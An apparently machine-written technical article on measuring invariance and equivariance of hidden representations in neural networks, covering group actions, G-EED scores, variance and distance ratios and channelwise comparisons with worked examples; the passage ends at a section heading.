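# Measuring the Invariance of Hidden Representations in Neural Networks, and Comparing It Across Models

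## What does it mean for a hidden representation to be invariant or equivariant?

A neural network is invariant to a transformation if its output stays the same when the input is transformed. For example, a classifier is invariant to rotation if it gives an overhead photograph of a ship the same label at every angle. Before producing the label, the network computes many intermediate sets of numbers, called hidden representations, which may change a great deal or hardly at all when the photograph is rotated. Researchers therefore measure the invariance of these representations separately from that of the output. They also measure equivariance, a more general property in which a representation changes by a fixed rule that depends only on the transformation.

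### Layers, channels and the latent space

A neural network computes in steps called layers. *What is an equivariant neural network?* (Lim and Nelson, 2022) describes the simplest kind of network for newcomers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a second list of numbers (the biases), and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights and biases. The resulting list is the hidden representation at that layer, and the next layer takes it as input.

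Many image networks use convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and records how strongly each filter matches the patch at each position. The results for one filter form a two-dimensional map called a channel, so a layer with 64 filters outputs 64 channels, with 64 numbers at every position. A colour photograph has the same form, with one channel each for red, green and blue.

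Splitting a network into two parts is often convenient. In *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022) split a network f into a feature extractor f₁, which turns the input into a vector, and a classifier f₂, which turns that vector into an output, so that f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)). The vectors f₁ produces lie in the latent space, and the number of coordinates in each vector is the latent dimension, or width. In ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, f₁ is the whole convolutional body, which outputs a vector of 2,048 numbers, and f₂ is only one linear layer and the softmax, which converts scores into probabilities.

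### Groups, actions and orbits

A transformation group, G, is a set of reversible transformations that includes the reverse of each member and the result of performing any two members in sequence. Every group contains the identity, which changes nothing. The rotations of a square image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group, C4. The eight rotations by multiples of 45 degrees form another, C8. Quarter turns only move pixels to new positions, but a 45-degree turn requires interpolating between pixels, so equations that hold exactly for C4 tend to hold only approximately for C8.

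An action is a rule for how each element of a group transforms some kind of object. If gx is the result of applying g to x, the rule must satisfy g₂(g₁x) = (g₂g₁)x, so that applying g₁ and then g₂ gives the same result as applying the combined element g₂g₁. The same group can act on different kinds of object by different rules. For example, C4 acts on images by rotating them, and it could act on a hidden vector by reordering its coordinates, changing some of their signs, or leaving it unchanged.

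The trivial action changes nothing, so gy = y for every g and every y. An action is faithful if every group element except the identity changes at least one y. Rotating images is a faithful action, since each of the three non-identity rotations changes at least one image.

The orbit of an input is the set of all versions of it that the group produces. For example, suppose a four-pixel image has 5 and 1 in the top row and 2 and 0 in the bottom row. A clockwise quarter turn puts 2 and 5 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row, and two more turns complete an orbit of four images. A uniformly grey image is unchanged by these turns, so its orbit contains only that image.

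### Invariance and equivariance

A function f is invariant under G if f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every g in G. It is equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x). The g on the left acts on inputs and the g on the right acts on outputs, and the two actions can differ. If every g leaves all outputs unchanged, the second equation becomes the first, so invariance is a special case of equivariance.

The four-pixel image is small enough to show the whole range of behaviors. The table lists the values of four summaries of the image across its orbit: the sum of the pixels; D, the diagonal from top left to bottom right minus the other diagonal; T, the top row minus the bottom row; and L, the left column minus the right column.

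| Clockwise rotation | Image (top row / bottom row) | Sum | D | T | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5 1 / 2 0 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 90° | 2 5 / 0 1 | 8 | −2 | 6 | −4 |
| 180° | 0 2 / 1 5 | 8 | 2 | −4 | −6 |
| 270° | 1 0 / 5 2 | 8 | −2 | −6 | 4 |

The sum is invariant. D is equivariant because each quarter turn flips its sign. This action is nontrivial, but it is not faithful, because a half turn leaves D unchanged. The pair (T, L) is equivariant under a faithful action, because each quarter turn replaces it with (L, −T). These rules hold for any four-pixel image.

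None of the rules in the table rotates a picture, because a pair of numbers has no spatial layout to rotate. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate term, same-equivariance, for the narrower case in which the representation undergoes the same transformation as the input, as when every channel of a layer rotates along with the image. It is easy to confuse equivariance in general with same-equivariance, and much of the trouble in measuring equivariance starts with that confusion.

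### Why a test of equivariance needs a stated action

To test a hidden layer for invariance, we run the network on x and on gx and compare f₁(x) with f₁(gx). We don't need to know how the layer works, because the trivial action, which leaves every vector unchanged, is available on every space. To test for equivariance, we compare f₁(gx) with g f₁(x), which is undefined until we specify how g acts on hidden vectors. Geometry determines how g acts on the input, but nothing determines how it acts on a vector of 2,048 learned numbers.

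A wrong guess about the rule makes an equivariant representation look as if it isn't equivariant. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) gives the example of the Sobel filter, a standard filter for detecting edges in one direction. When the image is turned by 180 degrees, the filter's response turns with it but also changes sign. A test that checks only for the turn would report a large error, even though the filter follows an exact rule. The column for T shows the same sign change, as 4 becomes −4.

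A claim of equivariance is informative only if it names a rule or a restricted family of rules, such as linear ones. If any rule were allowed, every layer f₁ that never sends two different inputs to the same vector would count as equivariant, however complicated its response to rotation. The rule could simply work out which input the hidden vector came from, transform that input, and apply f₁ again.

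If the layer merges inputs, there may be no rule for how the transformation acts on the representation. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, states that an action on the layer exists if and only if inputs that the layer has merged stay merged after the transformation. T alone fails this condition. The image above and its mirror image, which has 1 and 5 above 0 and 2, both have T = 4, but after a quarter turn one has T = 6 and the other T = −6, so no rule can compute the new T from the old T alone. Keeping L as well fixes this, because L determines the value of T after the quarter turn. Sun also points out that a constant representation, the same for every input, meets the condition trivially. Such a representation is also perfectly invariant, but it is useless because it carries no information about the input.

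A separate literature covers how to proceed when the hidden rule is unknown. The question of what invariance in one part of a network implies for the rest is simpler and has a complete answer.

### From the parts to the whole

Kvinge and colleagues prove a short proposition with two halves. One half says that an invariant feature extractor makes the whole network invariant. If f₁(gx) = f₁(x), then

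f(gx) = f₂(f₁(gx)) = f₂(f₁(x)) = f(x).

The classifier receives the same vector for x and gx, so it produces the same output. The same argument applies wherever the network is split, so once a layer is exactly invariant, every later layer is too. But if f₁(gx) and f₁(x) differ even slightly, they can fall on opposite sides of a boundary between classes, and f₂ will then give them different labels. Trained networks are generally not exactly invariant, so the guarantee is weaker in practice.

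The other half says that the converse fails: a network can be invariant although its parts are not. The proof is an example. Let the input be a pair of numbers (x, y), let the group consist of the identity and the swap (x, y) → (y, x), and let f be the average, (x + y)/2, which the swap plainly leaves alone. Now compute the average in two lopsided steps:

f₁(x, y) = (2x, y), and f₂(u, v) = (u + 2v)/4.

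Substituting gives (2x + 2y)/4, which is again the average. The input (3, 1) gives the hidden pair (6, 1) and the output 2. The swapped input (1, 3) gives the hidden pair (2, 3) and the same output, so the swap changes the hidden representation but not the output. f₁ also doesn't carry the swap over to the hidden pair, which would have become (1, 6). f₂ is not invariant under the swap either, since it sends (6, 1) to 2 and (1, 6) to 3.25.

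The example is valid, but its conclusion about equivariance depends on the choice of action. If the group acts on the hidden pair by (u, v) → (2v, u/2) instead of by a plain swap, f₁ is equivariant and f₂ is invariant. This rule is a legitimate action because applying it twice restores the original pair, and it carries (6, 1) to (2, 3), just as the network does. No choice of action makes f₁ invariant, which is a reason to treat invariance as the firmer of the two measurements.

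A network is equivariant if every layer is equivariant. The proposition also implies that a network may be equivariant even when none of its layers are, because later layers may undo the distortions of earlier ones.

### How networks come to be invariant

The most common method is data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly transformed copies of the examples with their labels unchanged. This encourages invariance but does not guarantee it. In *Training or Architecture?*, Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2021) trained a network with random rotations on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 85.5% of upright test images correctly and averaged 76.0% over all angles, but it classified only 44.7% of the images correctly at every angle.

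The alternative is to build the symmetry into the architecture, with equivariant layers followed by pooling, which merges the transformed versions by taking, for example, their maximum or average. If f₁ is equivariant and f₂ is invariant under the same hidden action, then f₂(f₁(gx)) = f₂(g f₁(x)) = f₂(f₁(x)), and the network is invariant whatever its weights. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) states that pooling over the orbit gives exact invariance for any weights, while augmentation only encourages it on the training distribution.

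Ordinary convolution is equivariant to shifts, apart from effects at the image's edges, but not to rotations. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, extended it to rotations by applying each filter in several orientations. Rotating the image then rotates and reorders the resulting channels, so the full set of channels is equivariant although no single channel is. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) applies this to medical images, using channels in groups of four, one for each quarter turn. A final pooling step over the four makes the classification invariant.

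The pooling comes last because a feature that is the same at every angle carries no information about whether the parts of an object are arranged correctly. Cohen and Welling tested this on randomly rotated handwritten digits. An ordinary network had an error rate of 5.03%, compared with 3.21% for one that pooled over rotations at every layer and 2.28% for one that stayed equivariant until after the last convolution. A good network may therefore be designed to have hidden layers that are far from invariant.

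### What accuracy leaves out

The traditional check for invariance is to transform the test images and see whether accuracy drops. Quiroga and colleagues call such checks accuracy-based and contrast them with activation-based measures, which use the network's intermediate values. Accuracy cannot show where a network discards a transformation. Kvinge and colleagues trained ordinary convolutional networks with rotation augmentation alongside networks with built-in C8 equivariance. Both kinds classified more than 98% of rotated digits correctly, but their hidden layers responded to rotation quite differently.

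Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a network is invariant. In the same study, the output probabilities of untrained networks with random weights varied less under rotation than those of the trained networks, probably because an untrained network barely responds to its input.

The location of the invariance matters most when someone reuses a network. People commonly keep a trained feature extractor and attach a new classifier for a new task. The new network inherits the invariance if f₁ is invariant, but not if the old classifier produced it. In the averaging example, a new classifier that reads off the first hidden coordinate returns 6 for the input (3, 1) and 2 for (1, 3).

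The question has become more pressing as some developers stop building symmetry into their networks. Schlesinger and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which networks without built-in symmetry, trained on many transformed inputs, outperformed equivariant ones using the same amount of compute. No theorem about the architecture guarantees that such networks have the symmetry, so researchers have to measure how closely each layer follows it. They can use, for instance, the G-EED scores that Kvinge and colleagues introduced, which average a network's departure from equivariance over a dataset.

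## How is the degree of invariance turned into a number?

To measure invariance, we transform an input, compare the resulting representation with the one an invariant network would produce, and average the discrepancy over many inputs and transformations. Kvinge and colleagues built the G-EED scores this way. The main difficulties are choosing what to compare the representation with and deciding what counts as a large discrepancy.

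### The general formula

The score needs a dataset D, a finite group G, a function f (a whole network or its first few layers), a rule for how G acts on the outputs of f, and a distance m between outputs. For each input x and each group element g, we run f on gx and measure how far the result lies from the expected output, written g f̂(x). The score is the average of all these distances:

E(f, G) = (1 / (|D| |G|)) Σₓ Σ_g m(f(gx), g f̂(x))

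Here |D| is the number of inputs and |G| the number of group elements. A lower score means f is closer to equivariant. If m is a similarity instead of a distance, Kvinge and colleagues put a minus sign in front of it, so that a lower score still means f is closer to equivariant.

If f is equivariant, the expected output for gx is g f(x), so the plain equivariance error that Schlesinger and colleagues describe is ‖f(gx) − g f(x)‖². G-EED replaces f(x) in the expected output with f̂(x), the average output over all versions of x that should produce the same output as x. These versions come from applying to x the group elements that leave every output unchanged. Those elements form a subgroup called the kernel of the action, and f̂(x) is the mean of f(gx) over all g in the kernel.

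If the action on outputs is faithful, the kernel contains only the identity, so f̂(x) is f(x). If the action is trivial, as it is when we test for invariance, the kernel is all of G, and f̂(x) is the mean of f over the orbit of x.

As the four-pixel image from the previous section turned, its diagonal difference D took the values 2, −2, 2, −2. In a test for invariance, the reference is their mean, 0, and every value lies 2 away from it, so the score is 2. In a test for equivariance under a sign flip at each quarter turn, the kernel contains the identity and the half turn, so the reference is the mean of the values at 0 and 180 degrees, which is 2. The expected outputs are then 2, −2, 2, −2, which match the observed values, so the score is 0.

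### Why the reference is an average

Comparing every version with f(x) would make an invariance score depend on which version is in the dataset. The top-minus-bottom difference T took the values 4, 6, −4 and −6. The distances from the first value are 0, 2, 8 and 10, which average 5, while the distances from the second are 2, 0, 10 and 12, which average 6. Measuring from the orbit mean avoids this problem, because the mean is 0 whichever version we start from, and the average distance from it is always 5.

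There is also a theoretical reason to measure distance from the orbit mean. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (2021) proves that averaging over orbits splits a function into two orthogonal parts, a symmetric part and a remainder that averages to zero. *Dimensionless machine learning* (2022) states the invariant case, in which averaging along the orbit is the orthogonal projection onto the invariant functions. The orbit mean is therefore the invariant function nearest to f, and the score measures roughly how far f is from it. The result assumes that every version of an input is equally likely in the data. It also defines "nearest" by squared distance, whereas Euclidean G-EED averages unsquared distances, so the interpretation is only approximate.

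Kvinge and colleagues prove that, for a continuous f and a faithful linear action, the score over the entire data distribution is zero only if f is equivariant on all inputs except a set of probability zero. The invariance case is simple because if every f(gx) equals the orbit mean, they all equal each other. In practice, the score is averaged over a finite sample, so a score of zero would establish invariance or equivariance only for the inputs in that sample.

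### The latent-space score and the constant M

For the latent space, Kvinge and colleagues test only for invariance, since nobody has to guess an action for that. They divide the average distance by a normalisation constant M:

E_latent(f, G) = (1/M) · (1 / (|D| |G|)) Σₓ Σ_g ‖f₁(gx) − f̂₁(x)‖

M is the average distance between the representations of different inputs in the dataset. (A second version uses cosine similarity for both m and M, and a channelwise version applies the general formula to convolutional layers.)

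Suppose the four quarter turns of an image give four latent vectors, each at distance 1 from their mean. If M is 2, the score is 0.5, and if M is 10, it is 0.1. The orbit is the same size in both cases, but when M is 2 the rotated versions are about as far from each other as from other images, whereas when M is 10 they form a tight cluster that a new classifier could easily treat as one object.

Without M, the score would depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Suppose the classifier applies softmax to Wz + b, where z is the latent vector. Multiplying every latent vector by c and dividing the weights W by c leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, because (W/c)(cz) + b = Wz + b. But every distance in the latent space grows by a factor of c, and so does the unnormalised score. With c = 100, the orbit above would score 100 instead of 1. M grows by the same factor, so the normalised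 score doesn't change.

M cancels only a factor that all coordinates share. We could also multiply a single coordinate by c and divide the matching column of W by c without changing the network's outputs. If that coordinate responds strongly to rotation and the others don't respond at all, a large c moves the normalised score towards that coordinate's score, however little the classifier relies on it. The latent-space score therefore describes the geometry of the representation, and reflects how the classifier uses it only indirectly.

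### How many inputs the score needs

To save computation, Kvinge and colleagues used 50 randomly chosen inputs for the average and 200 for M. For C8, measuring the orbits requires running the network on 400 images, and the 200 inputs for M give 19,900 pairs. They report that adding more inputs did not substantially change the results. They also masked each image to a circle, because rotating a square image by 45 degrees moves its corners, and the network might respond to the moved corners instead of the object's rotation.

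Quiroga and colleagues tested how much error small samples cause in their own measure, which gives a rough idea of what to expect for others. Compared with the value from 2,304 inputs and 2,304 transformations, the result was off by at most 10.6% with 24 of each and at most 1.5% with 385 of each. Fifty inputs and eight rotations give somewhat fewer values than their smallest sample, so I expect such a sample to distinguish a score of 0.2 from one of 0.5, but not 0.30 from 0.31.

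### A ceiling that depends on the group

The score for a representation with no invariance at all is not 1. Suppose that two versions of the same input lie as far apart as two unrelated inputs do, at a distance of about M. A standard identity, which Quiroga and colleagues also use, relates pairwise distances to distances from the mean: the mean squared distance over all pairs of points is twice the mean squared distance from the centre. "All pairs" here includes each point paired with itself, at distance 0. In an orbit of |G| points, these make up a fraction 1/|G| of the pairs, so

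2 × (mean squared distance from the orbit mean) = (1 − 1/|G|) M²

Dividing by 2M² and taking the square root gives a score of about √((1 − 1/|G|)/2). For a reflection, where |G| = 2, the score is 0.5, because the mean of two points is halfway between them. It is 0.61 for C4, 0.66 for C8 and 0.68 for the 16-element group that adds reflections to C8, and it approaches 0.71 as the group grows. The formula is exact when all the distances from the mean are equal, and slightly too high otherwise.

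A score of 0.4 is 80% of the ceiling for a reflection but about 60% of the ceiling for C8, so a network that scores 0.4 for both is not necessarily equally invariant to both. Dividing each score by its ceiling removes this particular distortion.

The ceiling is a reference point that measured values can exceed. If M comes from upright images only, a network whose representations change sharply at unfamiliar angles can place the versions of one image further apart than M. One can also measure the ceiling directly by grouping unrelated inputs into false orbits and scoring those. Schlesinger and colleagues similarly report each of their own measures beside a null baseline from shuffled pairs.

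### Firing rates

The idea of dividing the effect of a transformation by the ordinary variation between inputs predates G-EED. In *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009) applied it to single units, the individual numbers in a hidden layer. They treat each unit as a detector that fires when its value passes a threshold, set so that the unit fires on 1% of random inputs. They then transform the inputs that excite the unit most and record how often it still fires. The score is this local firing rate divided by the overall firing rate.

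Unlike with G-EED, a higher score means more invariance. A unit that fires on every transformed version of an input scores 100, and one that fires on them no more often than on random inputs scores 1. In a convolutional deep belief network, an early type of network that learned without labels, the score for three-dimensional rotation rose from 10.7 in the first layer to 19.3 in the second. This means first-layer units kept firing on about 11% of the transformed inputs, and second-layer units on about 19%.

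The transformed inputs in that test were neighbouring frames of a video, up to five frames before or after. The measure has the advantage of not needing a group. For example, turning an object in depth reveals surfaces that the original image does not show, so no group action on images describes it, and G-EED cannot measure invariance to it.

Using a threshold relies on the strong assumption that a high value means some feature is present and that the exact value hardly matters. With a threshold of 2, a unit whose value falls from 10 to 3 still counts as firing, while one whose value falls from 2.1 to 1.9 does not. Quiroga and colleagues object that nothing justifies the choice of 1%, that finding the threshold requires storing and sorting all of a unit's values, and that the notion of firing suits models of biological neurons better than modern networks.

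They also object to how Goodfellow and colleagues combine units. A network's score is the average over its best-scoring units, for instance the top 20%, and there is no method for choosing that proportion. There is a sensible reason to exclude the rest, though. A good representation might use some units for an object's identity and others for its orientation, and the orientation units would lower an average over all units.

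Quiroga and colleagues also tested the measure by training networks with increasingly strong augmentation, which should increase invariance. In many cases the networks trained with augmentation got worse scores than those trained without it. This is good evidence against the version of the measure they tested, but weak evidence against the original, because the two differ. They estimated the thresholds from a normal distribution to save memory, and their formula averages the local rate over all inputs, not only those that excite the unit most. The result is how often the unit fires on transformed data, which is a poor measure of whether it keeps responding to the same object.

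### Ratios of variances and of distances

Quiroga and colleagues instead propose a measure with no threshold. For each unit, they record its values in a table with one row per input and one column per transformation. The variance within a row measures how much the transformations change the unit's value, and the variance within a column measures how much it differs between inputs under the same transformation. Their measure, the normalised variance, is the average row variance divided by the average column variance.

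Suppose a unit has the values 1 and 3 for an image and its mirror image, and 5 and 7 for a second image and its mirror image. The variance between an image and its mirror image is 2, and the variance between the two images is 8, whether or not both are mirrored. The normalised variance is therefore 2/8 = 0.25. A value of 0 means exact invariance, and a value of 1 means that the transformation affects the unit as much as a change of input does.

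A unit that never changes would give a ratio of 0/0. *Discriminative Unsupervised Feature Learning with Exemplar Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) had already pointed out that, without normalisation, such a unit would count as perfectly invariant. Quiroga and colleagues set the score of a constant unit to 1 by convention, since the unit is of no use to the network. They assign infinity to a unit that is constant across inputs but changes under the transformation. This can happen at the edge of an image, where all the original pictures are black but shifting the object can bring it into view.

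Stretching one coordinate changes the latent-space G-EED but not the normalised variance, because each unit has its own denominator. However, the measure treats each unit in isolation. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, object that averaging over units assumes that they operate independently, whereas networks spread information across many units. Variance also works best when a unit's values cluster around one mean, which may not hold for a unit that responds to only some classes. For that case, Quiroga and colleagues offer a variant that averages the distances between pairs of values.

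Other researchers compare pairs of whole vectors. *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance* (Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann, 2019) divides the squared distance between the vectors for an image and a transformed copy by the average squared distance from that image's vector to those of the other images, then subtracts the result from 1. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi, 2024) divides the average distance between the vectors for two transformed versions of the same object by the average distance between the vectors for random pairs of images, using 10,000 pairs for each average. Neither measure needs an orbit mean, so both work for transformations, such as blurring, that don't form a group.

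The table shows how differently these measures score the same representation. In the first column of numbers, an image and its mirror image lie 2 apart and unrelated inputs lie 4 apart. In the next two columns, versions of the same input lie as far apart as unrelated inputs. The values hold if all coordinates behave alike and each pair consists of two different versions of the same input.

| Measure | Mirror images 2 apart, others 4 apart | No invariance, reflection | No invariance, C8 | Exact invariance |
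|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-space G-EED | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Normalised variance (Quiroga and colleagues) | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance ratio (Speicher and colleagues) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Invariance score (Hernández-García and colleagues) | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only G-EED has a maximum that depends on the group. The normalised variance avoids this because the usual sample variance formula divides by one less than the number of values, which exactly compensates for the size of the orbit.

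### Scoring the output with KL divergence

For a classifier's output probabilities, Kvinge and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution p is from another, q:

KL(p, q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The softmax G-EED is the average of KL(f(gx), f̂(x)), where f̂(x) is the mean of the output probabilities over the orbit. Using the mean keeps the divergence finite. KL(p, q) is infinite if q gives zero probability to a class that has nonzero probability under p, but the orbit mean gives nonzero probability to every class that any f(gx) does. The average cannot exceed the logarithm of |G|, which is 0.69 for a reflection and 2.08 for C8, so this score also depends on the size of the group.

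In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) compare the outputs for x and gx directly, which removes that upper limit. They also measure the squared distance between logits, the raw scores that softmax converts into probabilities. This is a stricter test because adding the same number to every logit changes the logits but not the probabilities.

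Softmax G-EED has no counterpart to M. Probabilities already share a fixed scale, so the rescaling problem doesn't arise, but a classifier that gives the classes similar probabilities gets a good (low) score almost automatically. Suppose a reflection reverses the predicted class in two networks, each with two classes. The score is 0.37 for a network whose probabilities go from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), but only 0.005 for one whose probabilities go from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.45, 0.55).

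Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022) make this criticism of the Jensen–Shannon divergence in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*. The divergence is the same as the softmax G-EED when the orbit has two members. Their alternative, effective invariance, is zero if the predicted class changes, and otherwise the geometric mean of the two confidence levels. Across 150 image classifiers, effective invariance correlated with accuracy at 0.91 or higher on four test sets. The Jensen–Shannon divergence correlated well with accuracy on the standard ImageNet images (−0.86) but hardly at all on some of the others.

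That correlation is useful for predicting accuracy, but it doesn't show that effective invariance is the better measure of invariance, because the formula includes confidence and confident models tend to be accurate. A network that gave each of 1,000 classes equal probability for every input would be perfectly invariant by definition, yet its effective invariance would be 0.001.

### When low deviation means insensitivity

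Untrained networks come close to this extreme, which is why they had the most invariant output probabilities, as measured by softmax G-EED, in the comparison by Kvinge and colleagues. Networks with built-in C8 equivariance came second and ordinary trained networks last. In the latent space, however, the untrained networks were the least invariant, and the gap between the two trained kinds was small by comparison.

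The two results are compatible because the latent-space score divides by M, which is small when a network barely distinguishes its inputs. A network therefore does not score as more invariant just because it is insensitive to all changes. The score measures the effect of rotation relative to the effect of changing the image, and this ratio is large in an untrained network.

The same weakness matters when developers train a network to lower its invariance error. Moskalev and colleagues added the unnormalised logit error to the training objective of a small network that classified rotated digits. Compared with augmentation alone, this lowered the error from 98.6 to 0.02, but it also lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 87.9%. They attribute this to what they call spectral decay, in which the network responds less to every change in the input, not only to rotation. For a linear network, they prove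 that minimising the error cannot increase the largest factor by which the weights stretch an input. But training a linear network this way weakens only its response to the difference between x and gx, so the evidence for a general loss of sensitivity comes from their experiments.

Shrinking all distances by the same factor does not improve a normalised objective. Hernández-García and colleagues trained a network on small photographs with a penalty that divides the distances between versions of an image by the distances between all images in the batch. Accuracy was 92.2% with the penalty and 91.5% without it. This is only suggestive, because the network and dataset differ from those of Moskalev and colleagues, but it is what we would expect from the argument for M.

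### Which data should M come from?

When the inputs come from a new distribution, M can be computed from the new data or from the training data, and the choice can change whether the network appears invariant. Suppose a network trained on digits maps photographs into a small region of its latent space. The versions of each photograph lie 0.5 from their mean, different photographs lie 1 apart, and different digits lie 10 apart. If M comes from the photographs, the score is 0.5, about three quarters of the ceiling for C8. If M comes from the digits, the score is 0.05, which looks like excellent invariance even though the network barely separates one photograph from another.

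Kvinge and colleagues tested their digit networks on noisy digits, unfamiliar alphabets and greyscale photographs, and computed M on this new data. They had in mind someone who freezes the network and uses distances in its latent space to solve a task on the new data. Computing M on the new data is the right choice for that purpose, because rotation does harm if it moves an image as far as a change of content would. If the original classifier stays in place and occasionally receives an unusual image, M from the training data may be more relevant, since it reflects the distances the classifier learned to work with.

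Computing M on the new data, however, makes the score depend on how varied the data are. A collection of nearly identical ships gives a smaller M than a mixture of ships, cars and buildings. The same network therefore gets a worse score on the ships, even if rotation moves every vector by the same amount. Reporting M and the unnormalised distance alongside the score lets a reader see which of the two has changed.

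## Should channels be compared one by one, or the representation as a whole?

The latent-space score compares complete vectors with a single distance. For the earlier layers of a convolutional network, Kvinge and colleagues instead compare each channel with its counterpart and average the results. This channelwise score can detect equivariance as well as invariance, but only if the channels keep their order when the image is rotated, which they don't in some exactly equivariant layers.

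### The channelwise score

Let f_ℓ be the first ℓ layers of a network, C the number of channels they output, and [f_ℓ(x)]ᵢ the i-th channel. Channelwise G-EED is

E_channel(f, G, ℓ) = −(1 / (|D| |G|)) Σₓ Σ_g (1/C) Σᵢ S([f_ℓ(gx)]ᵢ, g[f_ℓ(x)]ᵢ)

S is the cosine similarity of two maps, each treated as a list of pixel values. For maps without negative values, S is 1 if one map is a positive multiple of the other and 0 if no pixel is active in both. The minus sign keeps the convention that lower means more equivariant, so a perfect score is −1. The average f̂ from the general formula equals f here because rotating a map is a faithful action.

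A layer with no negative values scores at most −1/|G|, not 0, because G includes the identity, for which the similarity is always 1. This worst score is −0.25 for C4 and −0.125 for C8.

The score applies g to each channel [f_ℓ(x)]ᵢ, which assumes that g moves the channel's pixels in the same way as the image's pixels and keeps the channels in the same order. Kvinge and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not account for actions that reorder or mix the channels.

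### Four edge detectors

Suppose a layer has four channels, which detect the top, right, bottom and left edges of bright objects. Their filters are one filter in four orientations, so if g is a clockwise quarter turn, the second filter w₂ is gw₁. Turning both the image and the filter simply turns the resulting map. Writing ∗ for sliding a filter across an image, we get

w₂ ∗ (gx) = (gw₁) ∗ (gx) = g(w₁ ∗ x)

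Channel 2 of the turned image is therefore channel 1 of the original image, turned. Likewise, channels 3, 4 and 1 of the turned image are channels 2, 3 and 4 of the original, turned. This rule holds for every image, and four quarter turns return every channel to its place, so the layer is exactly equivariant.

An image of a bright square centered on a dark background stays the same after a quarter turn, so the layer's output does too. The table shows where each channel is active and where the channelwise score requires it to be active after the turn.

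| Channel | Before the turn | Expected after the turn | Actual after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (top edges) | top side | right side | top side |
| 2 (right edges) | right side | bottom side | right side |
| 3 (bottom edges) | bottom side | left side | bottom side |
| 4 (left edges) | left side | top side | left side |

The last two columns contain the same four maps, shifted by one place. The maps in each row have nothing in common (ignoring the corner pixels), so every similarity is 0. The similarities are also 0 for the half turn and the three-quarter turn, and only the identity contributes a 1. The layer scores −0.25, the worst possible score for C4, although it is exactly equivariant and its input never changed.

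The networks with built-in symmetry that Kvinge and colleagues tested reorder their channels in this way. The researchers knew the reordering from the design and accounted for it when scoring those networks. They scored the ordinary networks with the channels in fixed order, since no design specifies another one. An ordinary network that had learned the four edge detectors would therefore have scored badly. For this reason, Kvinge and colleagues conclude only that ordinary networks do not learn layers in which each channel simply turns with the image, which they call the naive action.

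One sentence in the paper's comparison of channelwise scores has the sign the wrong way round. It describes the score of the equivariant networks as "significantly higher" than that of the ordinary ones, and concludes that the equivariant networks are more equivariant. But the caption of the figure that plots these scores states that smaller values indicate more equivariance. The appendix also describes the equivariant networks as highly equivariant at all layers and the ordinary ones as substantially less so, so "higher" should read "lower". The passage containing the error also treats a rise in the score during training as a gain in equivariance, so it probably describes the similarity without its minus sign.

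### Comparing each channel with its best match

A natural repair is to let each channel match any other. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, score channel c under the transformation g as

max over c′ of S([f(gx)]_c, g[f(x)]_c′)

and average over the channels. Their S is Pearson correlation, which subtracts each map's mean before comparing. For the four edge detectors, every channel now has an exact match one place away, and the layer gets a perfect score of 1. Their averages for rotation cover the turns by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and leave out the identity, so no part of the score comes for free.

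They report this best-match score next to a same-channel score, which they call invariance. Their formula for the same-channel score compares a channel's map for the turned image with the same channel's map for the original image, without turning the map. In practice they presumably do turn it, because otherwise their own test, described below, would have come out differently. If so, a channel counts as invariant if its map turns with the image, and the best-match score can never be lower than the same-channel score, because the channel itself is one of the candidates. The gap between the two scores then indicates how far the layer represents different orientations in different channels.

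Bruintjes and colleagues tested the measure on two hand-built networks with three convolutional layers each. In the first, every filter was a round blob, so that rotating the image would only rotate each feature map. In the second, they cut corners out of the blobs to make filters that were rotated copies of one another. The scores showed the intended invariance in the first network and equivariance in the second, so the measure can detect equivariance when it is present. They did not test a network built to have no equivariance, where a measure that always picks the best match is most likely to go wrong.

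### How a best match can mislead

An action that reorders channels sends each channel to its own position, which is the same for every image. The best-match formula, however, allows several channels to share a match and a channel's match to change from one image to the next.

Channels can share a match harmlessly when the matches are exact, because two channels that both equal the same rotated map are duplicates of each other. But sharing partial matches can inflate the score. Suppose one channel traces the outline of whatever object is in the image, its map rotates with the image, and every other channel correlates with it at 0.6 because most activity occurs on the object. Every channel then has a match of at least 0.6 after any rotation, so the layer scores at least 0.6, even if the other channels detect features in only one orientation and no reordering of the channels comes close to aligning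 the maps.

Chance also inflates the score, and more so when there are more channels to choose from. Same-channel correlations between unrelated maps average zero, but the best of many such correlations is positive. Early in ResNet50, there are 64 channels with maps of 56 by 56 pixels. If the pixels were independent random numbers, the best chance match would have an average correlation of about 0.04. At the end of the convolutional body, with 2,048 channels and maps of 7 by 7, it would average about 0.47. Neighbouring pixels in real maps resemble each other, which makes good chance matches even more likely.

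This bias matters because Bruintjes and colleagues designed their measure to compare layers at different depths, and deeper layers typically have more channels and smaller maps. A null baseline would show how much of each score is due to chance. One could get it, for example, by matching the channels for a turned image with those for a different image. The bias would not explain their finding that narrower networks scored higher for shifts, because chance would favour wider networks.

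### Channels that mix

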